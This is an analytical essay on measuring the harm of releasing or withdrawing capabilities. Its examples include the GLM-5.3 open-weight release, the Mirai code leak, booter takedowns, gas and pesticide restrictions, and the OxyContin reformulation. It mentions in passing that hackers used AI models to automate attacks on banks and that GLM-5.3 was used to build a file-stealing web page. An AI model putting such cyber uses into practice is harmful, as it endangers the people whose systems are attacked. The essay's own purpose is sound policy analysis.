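Z.ai began offering GLM-5.3 as a service on 14 August 2026. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it held back the weights until 28 August because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

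More than a month later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had got out in April. In Lambert's view, incidents would have increased at a faster rate, but without a sudden jump. The warnings of disaster were in effect a falsifiable prediction, and Lambert thought the evidence was going against it.

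Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* recounts five major security problems that became public between 16 and 23 October. The most alarming was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Attackers made millions of attempts to use them, and Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the costly changes the software industry would have to make.

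The quiet September was weak evidence that open weights were harmless. Attackers need time to obtain servers, adapt a model and plan an intrusion, and victims may not notice for months. The Binance thieves infected their first computer more than four months before the theft. Defenders had the model too, so extra repairs could have offset extra attacks in the totals. A model can also have a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used in an attack. Lambert mentions that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using the Firefox browser.

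October's surge is no better evidence that open weights were dangerous. The Vanguard USA reports that the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws and built working exploits in early August, partly with OpenAI's tools. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz later found the same flaws independently. Hacktron found that leading closed models adapted the PHP exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tried failed. Hacktron sells AI security services, but its result fits the timing of Calif's work.

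The attempted attacks had other likely causes. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that technical details leaked well before a fix was ready, and that OpenAI's announcement then drew worldwide attention to the flaws. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure. Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. By 26 October, the research group Dream had identified 24 firewalls that attackers had taken over using one of the flaws. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers, but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

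Even when a case certainly involved an open-weight model, it may be impossible to attribute the harm to that model. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. We can't tell from this which of the models the hackers could have done without.

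### What the vulnerability counts can and can't show

Vulnerability disclosures had been rising steeply long before GLM-5.3. Google counted 5,045 in January 2026, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The security firm Rapid7 found twice as many serious disclosures in the second quarter as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026).

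When a trend is this steep, the result of an interrupted time series depends heavily on the shape the researcher assumes for the trend. A straight line through Google's January and July figures reaches about 13,200 in October, while a curve with constant percentage growth reaches about 15,100. If the October count were 14,000, a researcher using the straight line would report about 800 more disclosures than expected, and one using the curve would report about 1,100 fewer.

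Disclosures also lag behind discoveries. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said its systems had found 2,436 flaws in open-source projects, only 53 of which were public, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The other 2,383 would be counted after the launch, although Z.ai had found them before it. A disclosure is also not a harm in itself, because it often means that someone can now fix the flaw. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, expects the wave of discoveries to do more good than harm in the end, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*.

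Counts of the flaws that attackers exploit are a closer measure of harm, but they are small and depend on who is counting. Google's count rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that the firm VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, or about 74 a month, which is seven times Google's figure. A researcher who took the "before" number from one firm and the "after" number from the other could find a large rise or fall even if nothing had changed.

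Analysts also interpret the exploitation data differently. Google's figures show a 71% rise in exploited flaws, while Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Rapid7 counted 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter, and only 8% of the threat reports it tracked described AI as part of the operation. Google and Beek can both be right, because exploitation has grown much less than discovery. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. It warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that a single campaign or a vendor's disclosure schedule can easily change a monthly count.

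In August 2026, Google recorded 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before a fix existed), compared with an average of about nine a month over the previous seven months. A chart that marked GLM-5.3's release by month could mislead readers into linking the jump to the release, because the model's weights were public for only the last four days of August.

### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, which were unavailable from 12 June to 1 July. A temporary withdrawal has an advantage over a release because it gives researchers two dates to test instead of one. If the models had been adding to some harm, that harm should have fallen after the first date and risen again after the second, and few unrelated events would produce both changes.

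Public crime figures are too coarse for such a short gap. At Google's 2026 average of 18 exploited flaws a month, about 11 would normally turn up in 19 days. If they turn up independently of one another, the count would have to fall by more than half, to five or fewer, before a researcher could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Attacks that take months to prepare would also show up long after the models had returned.

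Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI, so anyone who lost access on 12 June had a new alternative four days later. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. If harm stayed level during the gap, the withdrawn models may have added little, or wrongdoers may have replaced them with GLM-5.2.

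Anthropic's internal records could make the episode usable as a natural experiment. The company would need daily counts of malicious requests, sorted by type, for the withdrawn models and for those that stayed available. It could then compare accounts that had relied on the withdrawn models with accounts that had used only the others. Other developers would have to provide figures on new accounts and bans for the same weeks, to show how many people had switched to their models. To estimate the harm from these requests, investigators would also need to link accounts to real intrusions and date each intrusion by when it happened, not by when the victim reported it. The estimate would still be for closed models with safeguards, not for models that people can download.

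### Restrictions on image tools

Restrictions on image generators may be easier to study, because the harmful images are often visible. People used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people, and its operators restricted the image tools in January 2026. Researchers could count such images on X before the tools opened, while they were open, and after the restriction.

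The count would have to extend beyond X. If the restriction cut the number of new images there from 10,000 a day to 1,000, while the number made with other tools rose from 5,000 to 11,000, counting only the images on X would suggest that the restriction prevented 9,000 images a day, when the true figure was 3,000. Reports to victim hotlines could help check the total, although publicity about Grok might also lead more people to report. Older images also continue to circulate, so harm to victims would fall more slowly than the production of new images. The Grok restriction is a candidate for a natural experiment, but comparing Grok's output before and after it would not be enough to estimate harm.

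### Planning a release so that others can study it

Developers could create better comparisons than those that arise by chance. When a developer gives early access to selected defenders, as Z.ai did, more organisations may apply than it can serve. The developer could then draw lots, give half of the applicants the model six weeks early, and compare intrusions in the two halves. This would measure how much early access helps defenders, but nobody can run an equivalent lottery among attackers. The estimate for defenders would probably be too low, because a flaw that one organisation reports gets fixed for everyone who uses the same software.

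A developer releasing open weights could at least randomise the release date. It would list ten acceptable weeks in advance and choose one by lot without announcing it. If the release had no effect, the chosen week would have a one-in-ten chance of showing the largest jump in attacks of the ten. If two developers did this separately, the chance of this happening to both would be one in a hundred. Randomising protects against coincidences like October's, but it works only for harms that appear quickly.

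Whatever the design, researchers have to record before the release which events count as outcomes, who will count them and how often, and promise not to change the definition midway. Records of vulnerabilities should include the dates of discovery and disclosure, and the model involved if known. Researchers should also name their comparison series in advance, publish several years of its history, and commit to measuring the effect either in absolute numbers or in proportions.

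The people arguing about the release should write down predictions with numbers. In April 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Claude Mythos Preview. Neither "disaster" nor Lambert's "fine" includes a number to check, and Lambert has since conceded that "fine" needed a clearer definition. A usable prediction would specify a data series, a period and a threshold. For example, one side might predict that six months after the release, the number of exploited flaws in exposed software will have grown at least 50% faster than in the comparison group. The other side might predict that the gap will stay under 10%.

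## What happened when attack tools and internet access spread

AI models have spread too fast and too widely to leave good comparison groups, but some older digital technologies spread less evenly. The details of some software flaws become public while those of others stay secret, police have shut down attack services on known dates, and Norwegian municipalities got broadband in different years. Researchers have used these differences to estimate how access to information and tools affects crime.

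### Publishing software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can tell only the company that makes it, or tell everyone. Telling everyone warns users and puts pressure on the company to write a patch, but it also informs attackers. As Arora, Nandkumar and Telang explain in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), the net effect could go either way. An attacker who makes k attempts on randomly chosen computers can expect

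successes = k × n × (1 − θ),

where n is the share of computers with the flaw and θ is the share of those whose owners have patched it. Publication tends to raise the number of attempts, because more attackers know about the flaw and attack code becomes cheaper to get. It also leads owners to patch, which raises θ and makes each attempt less rewarding.

To measure the balance, Arora and colleagues used 14 *honeypots*, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly selected flaws during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. Flaws that were still secret at the time served as the control group. All 328 eventually became public, so the researchers could later recognise attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

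The paper reports that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks per computer per day, with a standard error of 0.33, and that patching a published flaw removes 0.48. Neither figure is reliable. The table behind them shows attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods, but enters this as a *rise* of 1.96. The average of a series of changes depends only on the first and last values, so it is easy to recalculate. Attacks on published flaws went from 0.22 a day to 0.01, and attacks on secret flaws from 2.38 to 0.006, over eight intervals:

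[(0.01 − 0.22) − (0.006 − 2.38)] / 8 ≈ 0.27.

Attacks on published flaws therefore fell over the year. The estimate is positive only because attacks on secret flaws fell more, and the starting figure for secret flaws, 2.38, has a standard error of 2.22. The same correction nearly eliminates the apparent benefit of patching.

The paper's other models give conflicting estimates of how patching affects attacks. In one, which compares each flaw with itself over time, publication adds 0.11 attacks a day and patching adds another 0.17. In another, which allows for the time since publication and since the patch, patching removes about 31 attacks a day, although the average published flaw attracted only 0.45. Attackers tried 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few heavily attacked flaws can easily determine the result. Honeypots also record attempts rather than losses, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular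 organisation.

In the same data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after a flaw was published with one. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw. If so, releasing a patch protects people who install it promptly but puts everyone else at greater risk.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure of security flaws, where the finder makes the details public at once, with limited disclosure, where the finder withholds them from the public for a time. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the potential targets, and were more likely to begin on any given day after the flaw was reported. The total volume of attacks did not change, according to a summary of the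 paper from Temple University, but attacks came earlier in a flaw's life.

Attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, even if their number stays the same. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on computers that all start out unpatched, and owners patch a tenth of the computers each week. If the attempts are spread evenly over ten weeks, about 50 will hit an unpatched computer. If they are spread evenly over the first five weeks, about 75 will, but a study that counted only attempts would find no difference.

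The comparison's main weakness is that nobody randomly assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure. People may be more likely to publish full details when a flaw is easy to exploit or when the company has ignored them, and attackers might have exploited those flaws quickly even under limited disclosure.

### The Mirai leak

A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Operators often use them for *denial-of-service attacks*, which send a website or internet connection so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. Mirai, a program that builds botnets out of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, appeared on 1 August 2016. On 30 September, its author published the source code on HackForums, a large hacking forum. Anyone could then copy and change the code, and nobody could recall it, as with an open-weight model.

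In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai from August 2016 to February 2017. They collected 1,028 distinct samples of the program, only 24 of them from before the leak. They found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, which suggests several independent operators. They also recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. Three weeks after the leak, a botnet run from one of the newer groups attacked Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and disrupted Twitter, Netflix and PayPal.

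These figures describe what happened after the leak, but they don't measure its effect. The log of attacks began on 27 September, three days before the leak, so there is almost no earlier period to compare with. The honeypots that supplied about 40% of the samples began running only in November. VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, is the only source of samples from both before and after the leak. It received 24 in the eight weeks before and 570 in the 17 weeks after, a rise from about 3 a week to 33. This rise is hard to interpret, because people upload more samples of malware that is in the news, and a single operator can produce many samples by adapting the program to different devices.

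By contrast, the number of infected devices had already reached 200,000 to 300,000 in September, before the leak. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after someone adapted Mirai to exploit a flaw in home routers, and had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February. SecurityWeek reported that the network company Level 3 Communications counted more than twice as many infected devices after the leak as before it. Such counts depend heavily on the method. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai scanning from 55.4 million internet addresses over the whole period, about 90 times the peak number of infected devices, partly because devices change addresses.

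A causal estimate also requires knowing what the new operators would have done without the code. They could have used BASHLITE, an older program that infected similar devices. Imitation was also likely even without the leak, because nine days earlier Mirai's original operators had hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest attacks on record. According to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), Mirai's author apparently released the code out of fear of arrest, to have an excuse for possessing a copy.

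In *Tracking Mirai variants*, Liu and Wang (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples and attribute the spread of Mirai botnets to the release of the source code. The code was clearly reused widely, because later versions contain recognisable parts of the original. But the number of attacks that the leak added is unknown. Total attack counts from the following winter don't help much, because HackForums closed its market for hired attacks four weeks after the leak, which pushed the total down.

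### Shutting down attack services

That market sold access to *booters*, websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have shut down booters several times, and each takedown is the opposite of a release because it suddenly makes access harder.

Collier and colleagues used honeypots to count one common type of attack each week from June 2016 to April 2019. They fitted an interrupted time series model that accounted for the upward trend, the month and the Easter holidays. The table's last column multiplies the size of each fall by its duration, which gives how many normal weeks' worth of attacks did not happen.

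| Event | Average fall | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over Mirai, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

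Closing a forum section, which apparently took one phone call from the FBI to the forum's owner, had as much effect as any police operation. Removing only Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, achieved little.

Collier and colleagues found the falls in the data first and then looked for events to explain them, so some matches could be coincidences. Their timeline has 12 dated arrests, sentencings and shutdowns in those three years. A fall starting at a random time would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of coming within three weeks after one of these events. One match would be weak evidence, but five out of five would be unlikely by chance. The other seven events had no separate fall, and the researchers conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. They also note that other disruptions coincided with the Mirai sentencing.

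Differences between countries make it more plausible that the takedowns caused the fall in attacks. After the December 2018 seizures, attacks fell by 49% in the United States but by only 1% in France, which has its own French-language booters. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. An analyst who looked only at the world total would therefore have underestimated the fall elsewhere.

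Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same seizures using traffic records from internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, but their estimate of it was smaller. One booter quickly resumed under a new address. Collier and colleagues suggest the estimate was smaller because the traffic records ran only from October to January. Attacks normally rise around Christmas, so a study that doesn't adjust for the season will underestimate the drop.

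The best comparison group in this research comes from an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. Only people in the UK saw them. Collier and colleagues put attacks on each country on an index starting at 100 and compared the slopes of the trends:

| | Slope in 2017 | Slope during the campaign | Change |
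|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| United States | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

Subtracting the American change from the British one gives −4.8. The two countries had different slopes to begin with, but here absolute and proportional changes lead to the same conclusion, because growth stopped in the UK and sped up in the US. The comparison relies on attackers mostly choosing victims in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. Attacks on the UK began to rise again within a few months of the last adverts.

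A larger operation began in December 2022, when the police seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They worked with the police and hosted the warning page that replaced the seized websites, so they could see who tried to visit. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023, the police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours.

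The booters that returned lost 80–90% of their visitors. Attacks fell by only 20–40% after the first wave, and the effect lasted six weeks at most. The second wave had little effect on attacks. Many customers had probably moved to other booters, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had connected to more than one seized site. Judging the operation by traffic to the seized brands would therefore greatly overestimate its success.

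Vu and colleagues checked four sets of attack records, which makes the short duration convincing. However, their estimate combines the effects of several measures, because the police also arrested operators, bought adverts and ran fake booters that warned anyone who signed up. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study, argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would itself be a success. Attack counts alone would not show that change.

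The original spread of booters probably added more harm than a 30% fall in attacks after a takedown suggests. Suppose booters account for 10,000 attacks a week, and a takedown cuts this to 7,000 for six weeks. The missing 3,000 are the attacks that customers could not quickly arrange elsewhere. If nobody had ever built a booter, most of the 10,000 might never have happened, because many customers lack the skill to attack anyone themselves. After a takedown, these customers still know that such services exist and roughly where to look for a new one.

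### Broadband in Norway

Nearly everyone uses broadband lawfully, unlike attack tools such as Mirai and booters. A public programme extended broadband across Norway between 2000 and 2008, but because funding was limited, some municipalities got access years before others. In *Broadband Internet*, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013) used this staggered rollout to study sex crime.

The researchers used only the part of internet use that resulted from the rollout, a method known as *instrumental variables*. Comparing internet users with non-users would be misleading because the two groups differ in age, income and much else. In effect, the researchers compared the change in reported crime in municipalities where coverage grew early with the change over the same years where it grew late, much as in a difference-in-differences analysis. They found that internet use substantially increased reported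 rapes and other sex crimes.

Recorded crime can rise without any increase in offences if victims report a larger share of them. Suppose a municipality has 100 offences a year and victims report 10. If broadband makes victims more willing to report crimes and they report 12, recorded crime rises by 20% even though there are still 100 offences. Recorded crime would rise by the same amount if offences rose to 120 and victims still reported a tenth of them.

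Bhuller and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways the internet could raise the number of reports. It could make victims more likely to report, bring potential offenders into contact with potential victims, or make people more likely to offend. Each should affect police records differently. For instance, if the whole rise came from victims who would previously have kept silent, the records should contain more old cases and more cases with little evidence, and a smaller share of reports should lead to charges. The researchers conclude that the internet did make people more likely to offend, and they consider greater use of pornography a plausible reason.

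The increase in reports is better established than the reason for it. The rollout allows a comparison between places with and without broadband, but broadband brought pornography, dating sites, chat rooms and information for victims all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The estimate also assumes that the municipalities that got broadband early were not already on a different trend. Offenders also travel, and if someone from a connected municipality commits a crime in an unconnected one, the comparison will understate the effect.

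### New offenders, defenders and duration

None of these studies counted offenders directly, so the number of new ones is the least certain part of each case. The 33 groups of Mirai servers are the closest thing to a count, although one person could run several groups and several people could share one. Total attack capacity did not grow in proportion to the number of operators, because they competed for the same poorly protected devices. Mirai attacks also targeted 47 of the 484 control-server addresses. If 30 newcomers evenly divide a fixed stock of 300,000 devices, each gets a botnet of 10,000. Together they can attack more victims at once, but each attack will be weaker than one from the original botnet.

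Booters provide better evidence that easy access draws in people who would not otherwise attack anyone. Collier and colleagues argue that the British adverts mainly put off newcomers. If so, most of the growth before the campaign came from new customers rather than from existing ones attacking more often. The customers also seem to have had little technical skill, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

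Defenders reacted fastest when one organisation could fix the problem for everybody. After the November 2016 attack on routers cut off service to its customers, Deutsche Telekom soon patched its devices, and the number of Mirai infections fell. By February 2017, infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, once the worst affected, had dropped by 98.5%, which suggests that the company had intervened. Progress was much slower where millions of individual owners had to act. The police were slower still. Booter operators recovered within hours or days, but four years passed between the large police operations against them in 2018 and 2022. The next wave of operations followed within five months.

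Spreading a tool or a piece of information had far longer-lasting effects than taking one away. The longest fall in booter attacks came after HackForums closed its market, and lasted 13 weeks worldwide and 15 weeks in the UK, France and the Netherlands. In Arora and colleagues' data, the published flaws that attackers were still trying to exploit had been public for two and a half years on average, and the oldest for almost six. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that Mirai's descendants still infect the same kinds of cameras and routers nearly ten years after the leak. A takedown in March 2026 left only 9% of the reported control addresses for one descendant, Aisuru, active. The number of reported addresses then rose to more than double its level before the takedown.

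## What happened when access to lethal means and drugs changed

After the police takedowns, many booter customers switched to other booters. Public health researchers can measure this kind of switching, called *substitution*, more completely, because official records cover deaths by every means. If a restriction prevents 100 deaths by one means but leads to 30 more by other means, there are 70 fewer deaths overall.

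The net effect depends on how many people switch and on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose N people would have used the restricted means, which kills a share p of them. If a share s switch to an alternative that kills a share q of its users, then

deaths prevented = N × (p − s × q).

Suppose a restriction stops 1,000 people from using a method that kills 10% of its users (p), and 60% of them (s) switch to an alternative that kills 5% (q). The restriction prevents 100 deaths and the alternative causes 30, so there are 70 fewer deaths even though most people switched. If the alternative killed 20% of its users, it would cause 120 deaths, and the restriction would increase total deaths by 20.

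### Domestic gas in Britain

Until the 1960s, British homes used a toxic gas made from coal, which accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then switched to less toxic gas, mainly for commercial reasons. The psychiatrist Norman Kreitman made the case widely known in 1976.

The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* gives suicide rates before and after the change. The table rescales them so each total starts at 100. The last column is the ratio of the rise in suicides by other means to the fall in gas suicides.

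| | Gas | Other means | All suicides | Share of the fall replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43 → 7 | 57 → 60 | 100 → 67 | 8% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 46 → 2 | 54 → 87 | 100 → 90 | 77% |
| Northern Ireland, 1964 to 1988 | 38 → 0 | 62 → 179 | 100 → 179 | 307% |

Substitution can't explain the Northern Ireland figure, because suicides by other means rose by three times as much as gas suicides fell. Something else must have pushed suicides up over those 24 years, and the review mentions civil disorder. Similar changes could have inflated the Scottish figure or hidden some switching in England and Wales. The main weakness of the gas evidence is that the table compares each place only with its own past, so it counts every later change in suicides by other means as a response to the change in gas.

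The estimate of substitution also depends on the years chosen. Another study in the same review found that gas suicides in England and Wales fell by 93% while suicides by other means rose by 28%. With the starting shares in the table, these figures imply that the rise in other suicides offset about 40% of the fall in gas suicides, rather than 8%. On either estimate, total suicides fell by roughly a quarter to a third.

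Other countries also changed their gas supply. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a 2025 overview of such reviews, reports results for 13 countries, and gas suicides fell in all of them. Suicides by other means rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. Some substitution therefore seems common, but its size is uncertain. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that substitution in England and Wales was most apparent among women and younger men.

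### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest rates in the world. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* attributes the rise that began in the 1960s to the spread of pesticides among small farmers. The government banned the most toxic products in stages, and by 2005 the rate had fallen to 24.

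*Policymaking 'under the radar'* reports that the decline tracked pesticide regulation more closely than it tracked employment, divorce, civil conflict or the total amount of pesticide used. The last comparison suggests that the toxicity of the products mattered more than their quantity. The strongest rival explanation is that patients reached hospital faster and doctors treated them better. Both improvements would have saved people no matter what they had taken, so the bans probably explain only part of the decline.

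The government banned three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports these rates per 100,000 people:

| | 2011 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 8.5 | 4.2 | −4.3 |
| Other means | 9.9 | 10.1 | +0.2 |
| All suicides | 18.3 | 14.3 | −4.0 |

A rise in suicides by other means offset about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides. The study had no comparison country, so it extended the 2001–2010 trend to 2015. Sri Lanka had 937 fewer pesticide suicides that year than the trend implied (95% interval 574 to 1,389).

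Pesticide self-poisoning nevertheless remained the most common form of self-harm in rural areas. The bans seem to have reduced the fatality rate of attempts much more than the number of attempts. Many people probably switched to a product that was still on sale (a high s in the formula) and survived (a low q).

### A book that spread information

*Final Exit*, a best-seller published in 1991, recommended particular methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. The book gave readers information but did not make any product easier to obtain.

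Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City in the year before and the year after the publication of a book that recommended ways to die by suicide. Deaths by a method the book recommended rose substantially. The changes in deaths by other methods and in the overall suicide rate were too small to distinguish from chance.

A national follow-up in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) had similar results. Between 1990 and 1991, deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437, and deaths by another rose from 3,143 to 3,314. The follow-up found no change in the total number of suicides.

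These results suggest that the book affected how people died but not how many did, although the national total varies too much by chance to establish this. The two recommended methods accounted for 274 more deaths than the year before. The United States had about 31,000 suicides a year, so the difference between two years has a standard error of about √(2 × 31,000) ≈ 249 from chance alone. Even if all 274 deaths were additional, the rise in the national total would probably have been indistinguishable from chance. Comparing two years also can't establish that the book caused the increase in deaths by these methods, as the follow-up acknowledges.

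Evidence from longer periods suggests that new methods can raise the total number of suicides. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which a new method became common, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Overall suicide rates generally rose, though by different amounts. The paper assumes that 30% of the deaths by the new methods would not otherwise have happened, which gives between 205 and 312 additional deaths a year, depending on the period.

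The 30% is roughly the fall in *all* suicides after Britain's gas changed. The paper should instead have used the share of deaths by one method that would not have happened by another if the first had been unavailable. That share was 92% or about 60% in the two estimates for England and Wales above. If the new methods resembled gas, they added at least twice as many deaths as the paper calculates.

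### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in the United States in 1996. Each tablet released a large dose over 12 hours, and people who misused the drug found ways to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue stopped supplying the original tablets to pharmacies and sold only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve.

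The new version of OxyContin replaced the old one in every state, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states with different rates of misuse before the change. The share of people misusing OxyContin had ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. For each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, misuse fell by a further 0.8 points, and heroin deaths in 2013 were 2.5 per 100,000 people higher than they would otherwise have been. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of misuse removed.

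No two states differed by a full percentage point. A more typical difference between states, one standard deviation, corresponds to 0.57 additional heroin deaths per 100,000, which is still more than half the average rate before the change.

The timing supports a causal link. Before 2010, heroin deaths were no more common in states with high OxyContin misuse than in other states, and they weren't rising faster there. A gap between the two groups opened the year after the reformulation. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict this gap, which counts against explanations based on broader opioid policies.

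Critics point out that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Florida also closed many pill mills, clinics that sold opioids freely, around 2010. These clinics had supplied users in Kentucky and West Virginia too. Leaving out all three states lowers the estimate from 2.5 to 2.2 deaths, so Florida's crackdown explains little of the estimate.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula's estimates for total overdose deaths lean towards an increase, but they are too imprecise to exclude a modest reduction. They conclude that substitution completely cancelled the benefit of the reformulation because total deaths did not fall, but "completely" is too strong given that imprecision.

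They also attribute as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013 to the reformulation. Heroin deaths rose by 101%, and they calculate that the rise would have been 21% without the reformulation. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison between real states because it required predicting what would happen in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) followed the same states until 2017 and found a much worse result. They estimate that the reformulation raised the national overdose death rate by 14% in 2013 and by more than 100% in 2017. In the states with the most earlier misuse, deaths involving synthetic opioids such as fentanyl began to climb in 2013. Deaths involving cocaine, mostly in combination with synthetic opioids, rose later. Powell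 and Pacula argue that the reformulation sent customers to illegal sellers, who met the extra demand with fentanyl, a cheaper and more potent drug than heroin.

Supporters of the reformulation had hoped that fewer people would start misusing opioids, so the benefits would grow over time. Powell and Pacula found no sign of this by 2017. Admissions for heroin treatment rose faster in the more exposed states, even among people who had never been treated before.

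The 2017 estimate is less reliable than the one for 2013 because it assumes that, without the reformulation, overdose deaths in states with high and low misuse would have followed parallel trends for seven years. If fentanyl reached the high-misuse states first because of trafficking routes, the calculation would wrongly attribute some of the resulting deaths to the reformulation. The national figure again relies on a hypothetical country without OxyContin misuse, where overdose deaths would have gradually fallen after 2010. Powell and Pacula acknowledge that this fall may come from extrapolating too far.

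### The states where OxyContin started slowly

When OxyContin came on the market, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe such drugs on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) draws on court documents from Purdue, OxyContin's maker. Before the launch, researchers working for Purdue found that doctors in the triplicate states disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny, and recommended promoting the drug elsewhere. In 2000, pharmacies and other outlets in the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as in the triplicate states.

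Before 1996, the triplicate states had *higher* rates of overdose death, and the two groups were on similar trends. The order reversed within a few years of the launch, and the gap kept widening. Relative to the triplicate states, the others had this many additional overdose deaths per 100,000 people each year:

| Period | Additional deaths | Increase over the estimated counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
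| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert, Evans and colleagues calculate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had also had triplicate programmes in 1996. These figures already allow for substitution between drugs, because there would have been no gap in total overdose deaths if people in the triplicate states had died from other drugs instead.

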